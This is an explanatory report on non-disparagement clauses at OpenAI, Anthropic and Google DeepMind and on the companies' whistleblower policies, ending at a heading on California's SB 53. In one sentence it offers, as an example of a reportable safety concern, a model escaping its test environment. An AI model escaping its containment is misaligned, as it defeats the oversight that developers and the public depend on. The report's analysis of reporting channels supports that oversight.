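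The messages people received varied in wording. One recipient quoted OpenAI's statement that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another, who had worked there in 2017, quoted a message "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". (A non-solicitation provision bars a former employee from recruiting colleagues or winning over clients.) The first message covers the whole agreement, including the term that kept it secret, but only states an intention. The second actually releases the recipient, but only from those two provisions.

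The 2017 employee wanted to say publicly that OpenAI had granted the release, then noticed that the duty not to acknowledge the clause was still in force. According to the excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, signers had promised to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever" and were liable for damages if they did not. The employee asked human resources in writing for permission to mention the old clause, and received it. Others may have had the same doubt and not asked.

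A former employee who had gone on to work with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did not know what legal status a release by email had. OpenAI had emailed to say that it would release this person from the non-disparagement provision in the general release and did not intend to enforce similar provisions in other documents. But the original agreement allowed changes only in a writing signed by both parties.

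A court would probably not let OpenAI rely on that term. The company was giving up its own rights rather than adding a duty, and it had publicly announced this. The same person had also received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Even so, OpenAI could have removed the doubt by countersigning one page for each signer.

#### Mutual clauses

In a mutual clause, both sides promise not to criticise each other. OpenAI had a reason to treat these clauses separately, because a person who negotiated for one might not want to lose the company's promise. But OpenAI could have released the individual from their promise and kept its own.

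Piper believed the exception covered Sutskever and probably the Anthropic leaders who had left OpenAI together. Hilton guessed it covered the Anthropic group and perhaps a handful of other senior people. If they were right, the exception applied to few people, but they included a former leader of the superalignment team and the heads of a rival developer, who were among those best placed to judge OpenAI's conduct. Because OpenAI did not name these people, the public could not tell whether they were holding back criticism by choice.

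#### How many people OpenAI released

Soon after the memo, LessWrong users compiled a list of former OpenAI staff. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, they estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreement, and found that only five had publicly reported being released. They were especially worried about people who had moved into AI policy or safety testing, including the head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anyone in such a job who had secretly promised not to criticise OpenAI would have a hidden conflict of interest.

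LessWrong users proposed a remedy modelled on the "warrant canary". US telephone and internet companies may receive secret government orders for customer data and be forbidden to mention them, so some publish a statement that they have never received one and delete it if they do. The users asked former OpenAI staff who were free to speak to say so. The more who did, the more noticeable the silence of the others would become.

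Five out of 500 is weak evidence that OpenAI had failed to release people, however. Some of those on the list had never signed, and the post's editors removed three people in prominent jobs after they said so. Hilton, who had received a release himself, said others might not announce theirs because some were still deciding what to say, others did not want to be associated with a controversy, and many had no wish to criticise their old employer and so saw little to announce. He also acknowledged that some legal ambiguity and other ways to retaliate remained.

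Piper answered the doubts in the same discussion, writing that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had withdrawn the clause widely. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the memo all later told her that OpenAI had released them, and many others had since confirmed the same. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive it, but those she knew of could get a release by writing to human resources.

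Her evidence is better than the count of public confirmations because it includes people who told her privately. Her sample is not random, since people who talk to reporters differ from those who do not. But former staff who were still bound had a strong motive to contact her anonymously, and she had heard from none. One of the people behind the list replied that the silence of those in policy jobs still looked strange, because they had the most to gain from clearing the matter up. That is a fair point about them, but it hardly changes the estimate for everyone else.

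OpenAI's release failed most clearly for people who signed before 2019. They had to know that the offer existed, decide that it applied to them, and then ask for release from the company that had bound them.

### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

OpenAI's memo dealt with criticism, but its agreements may also have restricted reports to the authorities. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on a letter sent on behalf of OpenAI whistleblowers to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. The whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC awards for useful reports. They also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations. Such terms could break Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede such reports.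 The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to make it tell past and current staff about their right to report.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. A staff policy is little help to a former employee reading an old contract. If that contract still appears to require the company's consent before they report to a regulator, the company has to correct it in writing, as it does with a ban on criticism.

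In late July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Sam Altman and asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would refrain from enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI replied by letter, and on 1 August Altman wrote on X that in May the company had "voided" the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with its power to cancel vested equity.

"Voided" is a stronger word than some of the emails used, and Altman did not mention the exception for mutual clauses. If OpenAI sued a former employee, the employee could show a judge the post, which would make the suit much harder to win. But the post would serve as a defence after the company had sued, and many people would rather have a letter that prevents the suit.

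Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024) describes another letter, sent by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan on 8 August. They asked whether federal intervention was necessary and gave the company until 22 August to address five subjects, including its letter to the senators about the non-disparagement provisions, its employee handbook and the telephone line on which staff could raise concerns. Such letters cannot free anyone from a contract, but they make a company state its position to people who can call it to a hearing, and that statement is hard to take back.

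### Anthropic's statement on LessWrong

According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, it had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard documents since 1 June 2024, about two weeks after the OpenAI story, but it had not told the public. The subject came up when Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident from private information that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, and to keep them secret, in return for a significant payment.

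Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July 2024 that the company had never tied a non-disparagement agreement to vested equity. He wrote that it had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had since recognised that this conflicted with its mission. He said that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreement against signers who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company.

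People leaving Anthropic had less at stake than those leaving OpenAI. Anyone who refused severance lost the money on offer, perhaps some weeks or months of pay, but kept the equity they had already earned. One participant in the discussion, a startup founder, had received severance templates from an investor and a law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. Anthropic may simply have used its lawyers' standard form, which would explain why the clause was there, though the company had presented itself as one that its employees could hold to account.

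McCandlish had also written that some earlier agreements were "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A former employee who left in mid-2022 disagreed, reporting that their agreement explicitly forbade discussing its existence or terms. The company then clarified that it did not deny offering secret agreements, and that everyone was now free to talk about them. This is the plainest permission any of the three companies gave. Once signers can say a clause exists, journalists can ask them about it and colleagues can compare their contracts.

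Anthropic's offer on criticism itself was narrower, since it promised only not to enforce the clause, and only for safety concerns. The same former employee asked whether the company would still enforce it over anything else. Anthropic later released this person from the clause entirely, but the former employee noted that it remained unclear where other signers stood. Signers who wanted the same treatment could write to human resources at an address the company provided.

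Anthropic also wrote that it would keep honouring its own non-disparagement obligations, for example under mutual agreements. Read literally, this means that Anthropic would still not criticise people it had promised not to disparage, so those people lose nothing. OpenAI's exception kept the individual's obligations in force as well.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will test and restrict dangerous models. In October 2024, Anthropic committed in this policy not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, job candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any agreement it offered with such a clause would leave the signer free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause existed.

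This commitment goes further than a change of template because it also limits individually negotiated agreements. Anthropic can still forbid criticism unrelated to safety. It can also rewrite the policy, and it issued a new version in February 2026. A former employee who wants to rely on the commitment should check that the current version still contains it, and would be safer with a personal release. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. That is accurate for new agreements, but people who had already signed received a narrower promise.

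### Google DeepMind's lifetime clauses

The clauses at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, became widely known more than two years later, after an engineer named Sofia Liguori broke hers. Liguori, who had worked in London on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, officially resigned on 20 October 2026. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. These included Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing deal with Israel, and an April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon on classified AI work.

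She had first tried to change the company from within. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Project Nimbus in a team meeting, and that the company deleted links she had posted internally if they contained the word "genocide". She and more than 600 colleagues also unsuccessfully petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the Pentagon deal.

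Liguori told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life, but that she had decided to ignore the restriction. She told Breese that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different". In Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026), she urged others to speak, saying that the boundaries people perceive differ from "the real boundaries".

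Her example led other British staff to read their own contracts, where they found similar clauses. The Washington Post reported on 3 November that it had examined one contract and interviewed two employees. Dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion, and some of them compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Staff asked the company to remove the clause from their contracts.

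Google said that it did not apply the clause to people who had left, and that it had changed the contracts it gave to new staff.

Accounts of the first answer differ in strength. Breese writes that an executive told UK staff that the company "will not enforce" the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, also drawing on the Post, reports that Google does not plan to enforce it. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the company "does not apply" the restriction to former employees. These could be, respectively, a commitment, a forecast and a description of past practice. A former employee deciding whether to publish needs to know which one the executive meant, and a signed release would settle the question.

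If Google never means to use the clause, it gives up nothing by releasing people, so keeping it invites suspicion. One employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google could reply that nobody has shown that it ever sued a DeepMind employee under the clause, and that amending every old contract takes work. Its motive may also be innocent, since large companies often leave old contracts alone out of inertia or because their lawyers like to keep options open, but the effect on the person who signed is much the same.

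The A.V. Club reports that Google has begun removing the non-disparagement agreement from new contracts, but Radar Digital reports that the company removed only the section that extended the ban beyond the end of employment. If Radar Digital is right, a newly hired researcher is still barred from criticising Google in public while working there. Google says that such staff can use its internal channels, but Liguori had already tried raising her objections inside the company.

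Google has not disclosed how many people at DeepMind signed the lifetime clause. UK law voids the clause to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, but much public criticism does not qualify as one. Liguori's case also shows the weakness of a release that covers only safety concerns. She objected to armies using technology that worked as intended. If Google had copied Anthropic's promise, she would have had to argue that opposing a military contract was a safety concern. Google's assurance has no reported limit of this kind, and in that respect it is broader than Anthropic's.

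### How the three releases compare

In the scores below, a company gets 2 for a choice if its handling of that choice leaves signers no reason to stay silent, 1 if it frees only some people or only part of what they might say, and 0 if signers gain nothing they could rely on. The scores reflect the companies' reported statements up to early December 2026. Adding them up would be misleading, because one badly handled choice can keep a person silent even if the company handled the other five well.

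| Choice | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | **1.** Most former staff; some who signed before 2019 had to ask | **2.** Anyone who signed | **1.** Former staff, but not current staff |
| Binding release or promise not to enforce | **1.** Some messages released people; others stated an intention | **1.** A promise not to enforce; at least one person got a full release | **0.** An assurance about enforcement |
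| Individual notice or public statement | **2.** Messages to individuals and a public statement | **1.** A public comment on a forum, with an address for questions | **1.** An executive's message to UK staff and a statement to the press |
| Whether signers may say the clause existed | **1.** Not clearly; one person asked and received permission | **2.** Yes, expressly | **Not scored.** Staff discussed the clause openly, and no report mentions a secrecy term |
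| Exceptions | **1.** Mutual clauses stay in force | **1.** The promise covers only safety concerns | **2.** None reported for former staff |
| New contracts | **2.** Clause removed from standard exit papers | **2.** Clause removed from standard agreements; the October 2024 policy protects safety criticism in any others | **1.** Ban after employment removed; a ban during employment may remain |

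## How to write and judge a whistleblower policy

A release from a non-disparagement agreement lets former staff criticise a company in public. But an employee who sees a team skip a safety test usually needs to reach someone who can fix the problem, with some assurance of keeping their job. A whistleblower policy should provide for both. It can also protect reports about dangers that break no law, which most US whistleblower rules do not cover.

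OpenAI and Anthropic have both published whistleblower policies. OpenAI's three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) came out in October 2024. The 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, replaced it and appears to be the latest version. Anthropic's policy of December 2025 covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic revised it internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The RSP itself, version 3.4 of which took effect in July 2026, also has a short section on reporting breaches.

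### How AIWI evaluated OpenAI's policy

AIWI compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems, the EU Whistleblowing Directive, and what OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute about its practices. The reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who convened the group that developed the international standard for whistleblowing systems, and Sonya Smallets, a San Francisco employment lawyer. Several others work for organisations that support whistleblowers, so the reviewers probably gave more weight to gaps in protection than to the burden on the company.

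AIWI found seven faults that it thought would deter well-informed staff from using the system for safety concerns:

- the Legal team controlled the process, although its main duty is to protect the company;
- the policy showed no independent oversight, such as accountability to the board;
- OpenAI had no visible way of measuring whether the system worked;
- people who reported had no assurance of hearing back;
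- at-will employment terms probably overrode the promise not to retaliate;
- staff could not tell which concerns would lead to an independent investigation;
- nothing explained who could learn a reporter's identity.

In its preliminary review of the 2026 version, AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. The three critical improvements were a central role for the Compliance team, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and deadlines for replying. AIWI describes the first two as partial fixes, so "3 of 5" is a generous count. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the findings arrived, so it is hard to know how much the evaluation influenced the new version.

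AIWI assessed OpenAI's documents, not its conduct. OpenAI may have good practices that it has not written down, or may not follow the ones it has written down. A written policy still matters because an employee deciding whether to report usually has little else to rely on.

### Who may report

OpenAI's 2024 policy covered officers, employees and "extended workers", such as contractors. The 2026 version adds interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company. If a contractor's concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency, OpenAI asks the contractor to report it first to their own employer, which decides whether to pass it on.

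Neither version's general rules mention former employees, the group that the non-disparagement agreements bound. The 2026 policy mentions them only in an appendix for the European Union, alongside job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and people who help someone else report. A former researcher in Paris may therefore have protection under the policy that one in San Francisco does not. In a company survey reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI answered that former employees could use some of its reporting channels, but it listed only current employees and contractors as protected from retaliation.

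According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic wrote its policy for employees and board members, but the policy also seems to cover research partners and organisations that test the company's models. AIWI planned to ask Anthropic exactly whom the policy covers. Outside testers may see a model before its release, so they need to know whether it covers them.

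A good policy names every group it covers. Otherwise, people who are unsure whether they are covered have to ask, and asking suggests that they have something to report. One insider quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for companies to publish their policies, found it uncomfortable to ask directly about whistleblowing procedures.

### What counts as a concern

In 2024, OpenAI treated a safety problem as misconduct only if it violated a law, a regulation or a company policy. Other objections, including those to launches, counted as "concerns about business or policy decisions", and OpenAI referred them to the teams responsible for the subject. A researcher who thought a launch was reckless could therefore expect the objection to go to the people in charge of the launch.

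OpenAI's 2026 policy defines two kinds of concern. Misconduct means breaking a law or an OpenAI policy, or creating a workplace health and safety risk. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI gives examples such as weak safeguards, new risks from a model's growing abilities, and gaps in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before its release. These concerns don't have to involve anything illegal, so an employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test environment could report that risk under the policy even if no whistleblower statute covered the warning.

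The boundary between AI safety concerns and misconduct is less clear. OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of an AI safety concern, but lists "intentional violations" of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If a team launches a model without finishing a required test, the correct category may depend on whether somebody skipped the test on purpose, which the person reporting it often cannot know. The 2024 policy did not make intent a condition. The category matters because OpenAI investigates misconduct formally and handles safety concerns differently.

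Anthropic's policy is narrower because a report must concern a breach of the RSP. An employee could report, for example, that the company had missed one of the reports on the risks of its models that the RSP commits it to publishing every three to six months. But an employee who thought the company was following the RSP and still taking unacceptable risks would have no breach to report. Missing a safety goal that Anthropic publishes alongside the RSP would not necessarily be a breach either, because the company commits to tracking and reporting on those goals, and may revise them.

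According to AIWI, Anthropic has other policies that cover other kinds of wrongdoing, but they were not public in December 2025. Anthropic lists two more channels for safety concerns, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting improvements, but it describes only the RSP channel as anonymous. It assesses the risk of its models helping hackers in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the anonymous channel might not cover an employee's concern that Anthropic had mishandled that risk.

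One advantage of the narrow scope is that an investigator can usually establish whether the company did what the RSP requires, whereas experts may disagree about whether something "could pose a risk of harm". To keep this advantage without turning other concerns away, a company could accept any good-faith concern about danger and state separately which ones will lead to a formal finding.

Employees may also see a company mislead outsiders about its models. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their policies explicitly covered five kinds of concern, including misleading statements to regulators, the public or evaluators. Anthropic said its policy covered such statements. OpenAI selected only the other four concerns, and neither version of its policy gives misleading statements as an example, although employees could report the worst cases as fraud.

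### OpenAI's separate route for safety concerns

OpenAI asks staff to discuss safety concerns through normal work channels first. Staff who feel uncomfortable doing so, or who think an issue needs more attention, can raise concerns at any time with the Compliance team or through the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject.

The review checks whether the right people have made the decision, or are making it, with enough information. Compliance may conclude that this is so, or it may send the concern to senior leaders, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the process is meant to help it make better safety decisions and "is not considered a formal investigation".

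This route works when decision-makers lack information, but it does little for a researcher when the decision-makers understand a risk and accept it. Suppose a researcher believes that a new model gives too much help with building weapons. If the Safety Advisory Group never saw the worrying test results, this route could get them to the group, perhaps before the launch. If the group saw them and approved the launch anyway, Compliance could close the matter by confirming that it had.

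There are good reasons to keep these concerns out of the misconduct process. In most disagreements about safety, nobody has broken a rule, and an investigation would put colleagues under suspicion for making a judgement. Frequent investigations might also lead product teams to shut safety staff out of meetings, as Joshua Achiam feared the Right to Warn demands would. And an investigator looking for broken rules might close a case after finding none, however dangerous the model was.

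But the safety route lacks much of what protects a reporter in an investigation. On that route, the policy does not require anyone to interview witnesses, reach findings or respond by a set date. The policy protects people from retaliation for "participating in an investigation", but a safety review is not an investigation. An expert who gives Compliance an unwelcome opinion would have to rely on the protection for helping someone else raise a concern, which probably applies but is less clear.

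Under the policy, staff who disagree with a decision should also consider whether the company made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, according to the policy, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. That is sensible advice for an ordinary dispute, but a nervous employee could take it as a reason not to report.

A company could keep the informal route and fix most of these weaknesses by setting a deadline for its answer, giving its reasons in writing, and letting the reporter ask for a formal investigation if those reasons do not address the danger.

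### Who receives reports, and the problem with company lawyers

In 2024, OpenAI staff could report concerns to their manager, human resources, the Legal team or the Integrity Line, and Legal answered questions about the policy. The 2026 version keeps Legal as an option, adds several recipients, including Compliance and the security investigators, and puts Compliance in charge of the Integrity Line.

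A company lawyer's client is the company. Someone who brings a safety problem to the Legal team may feel they are consulting a lawyer, but that lawyer has no duty to protect them and may later defend the company against them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made this criticism of OpenAI's channels in December 2025. The National Whistleblower Center, which AIWI quotes, advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially if lawyers handle the reports, because company lawyers need not pass a complaint to the government.

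Attorney-client privilege lets a client, here the company, keep legal advice secret. If a reporter sues over a dismissal, the company may try to use this privilege to withhold its lawyers' discussions of the report, which could show who knew about it and when. AIWI notes that the 2026 policy does not rule this out.

Company lawyers can also help someone who reports wrongdoing. They are used to keeping information confidential, and they may be the only people at the company who recognise that a manager's plan to dismiss the person is illegal. A company would find it hard to investigate a possible crime without legal advice. The policy should let lawyers advise but have someone else decide whether to open or close a case. It should tell staff plainly that company lawyers do not represent them and that they may consult their own.

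OpenAI has moved part of the way by making Compliance the coordinator. It also told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that the people handling reports could investigate senior managers, and bring in outside experts, without anyone's approval. That would be a strong safeguard, but the policy that staff read in 2026 omits it, and AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance was of Legal, human resources and the executives. OpenAI also told the institute that staff could report to a board member or a board committee, but neither version of the policy lists a board member or committee as a contact.

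OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and the security teams that may lead an investigation of a safety report may also have to look for leakers. An employee who has spoken to a journalist, or worries about seeming to have done so, therefore has good reason to avoid those teams. The policy would be more reassuring if it barred investigators from using information from good-faith reports to search for leaks.

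In December 2025, the main recipient of reports at Anthropic was the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer went to the company's President. The officer understands the Responsible Scaling Policy better than almost anyone, but also carries it out and approves decisions to develop or release models. Many reports of a breach will therefore concern something the officer approved, even if they don't accuse the officer of wrongdoing.

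In its current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to giving staff a choice of recipients for their concerns, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a concern is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. An executive with a seat on the board would satisfy that condition, so a cautious employee might still want to know whether the concern would reach a director from outside management.

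### Anonymity

OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). The line lets the company ask reporters questions without learning who they are. OpenAI's 2026 policy states that the company cannot see technical data that might identify an anonymous reporter. Anthropic uses a service from NAVEX, an outside provider. According to one employee, it gives each reporter a password for reading replies and adding information, and reporters can use it from a personal device, even after leaving the company.

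OpenAI's 2024 policy also banned staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The 2026 policy does not repeat the ban. Technical protection cannot replace it, because the contents of a report can still reveal who wrote it. Any policy should include the ban, which does not burden a company.

An employee who raises a concern anonymously is harder to identify when many colleagues have the same information. Anthropic commits to giving complete versions of its risk reports to at least 200 employees, and its Responsible Scaling Policy notes that these employees could object if they thought the public version left out too much.

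People who give their names need protection too. Under OpenAI's general rules, the company shares a reporter's name only with people who need to know it. Under the EU appendix, it also needs the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires disclosure. AIWI points out that staff elsewhere cannot tell whether they have the same right. A company that already follows the stricter rule in Europe could apply it everywhere.

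### Deadlines and investigations

The 2024 policy set no deadlines. People who gave their names might receive feedback "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis", and anonymous reporters had not even that assurance. The 2026 policy sets out the steps of a misconduct investigation:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigation team.
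3. The team gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke the law or a company policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with human resources and others who need to know, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
5. OpenAI tells the person who reported when it has resolved the matter, and gives an update within 30 days of the report "absent extenuating circumstances".
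6. For certain kinds of concern, including retaliation, discrimination and harassment, it may check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

OpenAI's policy provides for an update within 30 days but sets no deadline for reaching an outcome. The Future of Life Institute's survey sets a more demanding standard, in which a company acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. To earn the survey's top grade, a company must also let the reporter go to the board and to regulators if it misses a date. OpenAI's policy has no such consequence, so when the company is late, the employee just waits longer.

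An investigation can most easily go wrong at the fourth step, when the findings pass to a manager who helps choose the outcome. If the allegation is against a senior executive, the "appropriate manager" may be a close colleague of that executive or depend on them. OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee about serious allegations, but it does not say which ones it must report. A better rule would automatically send every allegation against an executive to the committee.

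Anthropic gives its board a firmer role. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) commits the company to documenting every report and the findings, and to updating the board each quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify the board and may also tell the public. The RSP requires investigations to be prompt but sets no deadline.

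### Reporting outside the company

In 2024 OpenAI already allowed staff to go to the SEC, the NLRB and any other agency that enforces the law. The 2026 policy adds Congress and links to the California attorney general's hotline, where staff can report breaches of SB 53 or potentially catastrophic safety problems. It also tells staff that they need not inform OpenAI first, which addresses a July 2024 complaint to the SEC in which whistleblowers said the company's agreements had required staff to get its consent before reporting. AIWI found that the 2026 policy omits several of SB 53's requirements.

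However, OpenAI's 2024 text was clearer about evidence, because it expressly allowed staff to give agencies "documents or other information". The 2026 version lets them "report concerns", and elsewhere treats taking documents outside the company's systems as theft "unless protected by law". An employee with an alarming test result must therefore work out whether the law protects copying it, which is a question for an independent lawyer. OpenAI could restore the 2024 wording without conceding anything new.

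OpenAI still does not allow staff to give its trade secrets to the press. It cites the importance of its technology to national security, and makes an exception for protected disclosures. The EU appendix explains when the law may protect a person who goes public, but staff elsewhere get no such guidance. Yet when the Future of Life Institute asked about protection for disclosures to outside parties, giving journalists and civil-society groups among its examples, OpenAI answered that it gave "full" protection. Its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies. Anyone using such survey answers to judge a policy should check them against the policy's text.

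Anthropic addresses public criticism in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) rather than in its reporting rules. Version 3.4 of the RSP keeps the October 2024 commitment that non-disparagement clauses will not stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI's policy has no equivalent commitment.

### What counts as retaliation and who can enforce the ban

OpenAI banned retaliation in 2024 without defining it. Its 2026 policy defines retaliation as any adverse action taken against people for using their rights under the policy, or to discourage them or others from raising concerns. The examples range from dismissal to a pattern of isolating someone. The policy also protects people who help someone else report or who refuse to take part in misconduct.

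It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion of this kind is necessary, since otherwise nobody who had filed a report could ever receive a bad review. But performance management is also the first explanation a retaliating manager would give. A company can handle this by having someone outside the person's chain of command review any dismissal, demotion or pay cut that follows a report.

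The examples don't mention equity. "Any adverse action" would probably cover excluding someone from a share sale, but after the events of 2024, OpenAI's staff have more reason than most to want that stated explicitly.

The Future of Life Institute also asked companies what happens after retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic both said their policies set out penalties for people who retaliate, and Anthropic said it also had a documented procedure for investigating such claims. None of the companies that answered said its policy promised specific remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement, so a manager might lose their job for retaliating while the person they punished got nothing.

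An employee who sued over OpenAI's policy itself would face a further difficulty. AIWI found that the 2026 text does not make the company's promise binding or warn staff that it may be voluntary. The "protected activity" section of Anthropic's policy treats internal reports of RSP breaches as legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic had in mind. The statement might help a dismissed employee in court, but a judge would still need a legal basis for enforcing it.

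Companies avoid binding promises partly because they fear that employees expecting dismissal will file a report to protect themselves. Requiring good faith and limiting the protected period would reduce that risk. A short clause could make the promise binding and provide an appeal:

> You may enforce this policy as a contract, even if your employment is at will. We will not dismiss you, cut your pay, restrict the sale of your equity or sue you because you raised a concern in good faith. If we dismiss or demote you within a year of your report, we must show that we would have done so even if you had not made the report. If you disagree with how we closed your concern, you may send it to the board's safety committee, which will answer you in writing within 30 days.

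### Appeals and published figures

Neither version of OpenAI's policy provides an appeal. Both warn that some people will be dissatisfied with the outcome, and AIWI criticised the 2026 text for not giving them a direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Staff can still go to a regulator, but a regulator may have no power over a danger that breaks no law, so an internal appeal matters most for the safety concerns that OpenAI reviews informally. Anthropic's RSP doesn't promise an appeal either, although staff have a choice of recipients and might be able to try a second one.

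Appeals would also show a company how often its own staff think it has handled a concern badly. AIWI wants companies to publish the appeal rate along with other figures, including:

- how many reports they received and resolved, and with what results;
- how many people complained of retaliation, and what share of reporters have since left;
- what share of reports were anonymous, and how this changed over time;
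- how far staff know about the system and trust it.

Few reports may mean that little goes wrong or that staff are afraid to use the system. A rising share of anonymous reports may mean that staff trust the reporting technology more or that they trust their managers less. Publishing several figures together makes each easier to interpret. A company with few reports is probably in better shape if its staff know about the policy and trust it than if they have never heard of it. A small company might identify people by publishing exact numbers, but it could give ranges or combine several years instead.

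Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic regularly publishes figures on whistleblower reports. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, and it once informally shared some usage information as part of a review with METR. It must already give its board a quarterly account of reports, so it must be counting them, and publishing a summary would take little extra work. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of about 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

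### One anonymous report, day by day

Suppose an OpenAI engineer learns that a team released a model before finishing a test required by the Preparedness Framework. The engineer reports it anonymously through the Integrity Line on Monday 1 June 2026. Compliance has to decide whether the report concerns misconduct or AI safety, and the policy sets out a timeline only for misconduct. OpenAI may follow a similar timeline for safety concerns, but staff have no written assurance that it will. The table assumes that the company finishes handling the report on 31 July.

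| Date | If Compliance treats it as misconduct | If Compliance treats it as an AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 June | OpenAI aims to have acknowledged the report | No date set |
| Wednesday 1 July | Last day for an update, unless there are extenuating circumstances | No date set |
| Friday 31 July | OpenAI tells the engineer the outcome, as far as privacy and law allow | OpenAI tells the engineer that the review has ended |
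| 30 August to 14 September | A possible check on the engineer, though the policy does not name this kind of concern | No check mentioned |

The report could stall as soon as Compliance classifies it. The policy does not require Compliance to tell the engineer which category it chose, and it gives the engineer no way to challenge the choice. If Compliance classifies the report as a safety concern, the engineer may hear nothing for weeks without Compliance missing a deadline.

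The misconduct route also has weaknesses. To stay anonymous, the engineer may leave out the date of a meeting or the name of the test, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report. OpenAI can ask for details through the Integrity Line, but the engineer has to log in to see the question, and each added detail makes the engineer easier to identify. On 1 July the company could meet its commitment by writing that the investigation was continuing. After that, the policy sets no date for another update until the case closes, and by then the model has been in public use for at least two months.

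The engineer could contact the attorney general's hotline at any point without telling OpenAI, so they don't have to wait for an internal answer. If the danger is urgent, waiting may be a mistake.

The final check does little for an anonymous reporter even when it applies. OpenAI does not know who the reporter is, so it cannot notice if a manager guesses who wrote the report and takes the engineer off a project in August. To complain of retaliation, the engineer would have to link the lost project to the report, revealing who wrote it. OpenAI could partly fix this problem by messaging every anonymous reporter through the Integrity Line 30 days after closing a case, asking whether anything had changed at work and offering a lawyer from outside the company.

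## How to comply with SB 53

The engineer in the last example depended on a policy that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite. SB 53 turns parts of such a policy into legal duties, though only for certain companies and mostly for the benefit of certain staff. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds to the state's Business and Professions Code a transparency chapter that requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It also adds whistleblower rules to the Labor Code (sections 1107 to 1107.2), under which staff may report a company for breaking the transparency chapter.

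### Which companies and staff the law covers

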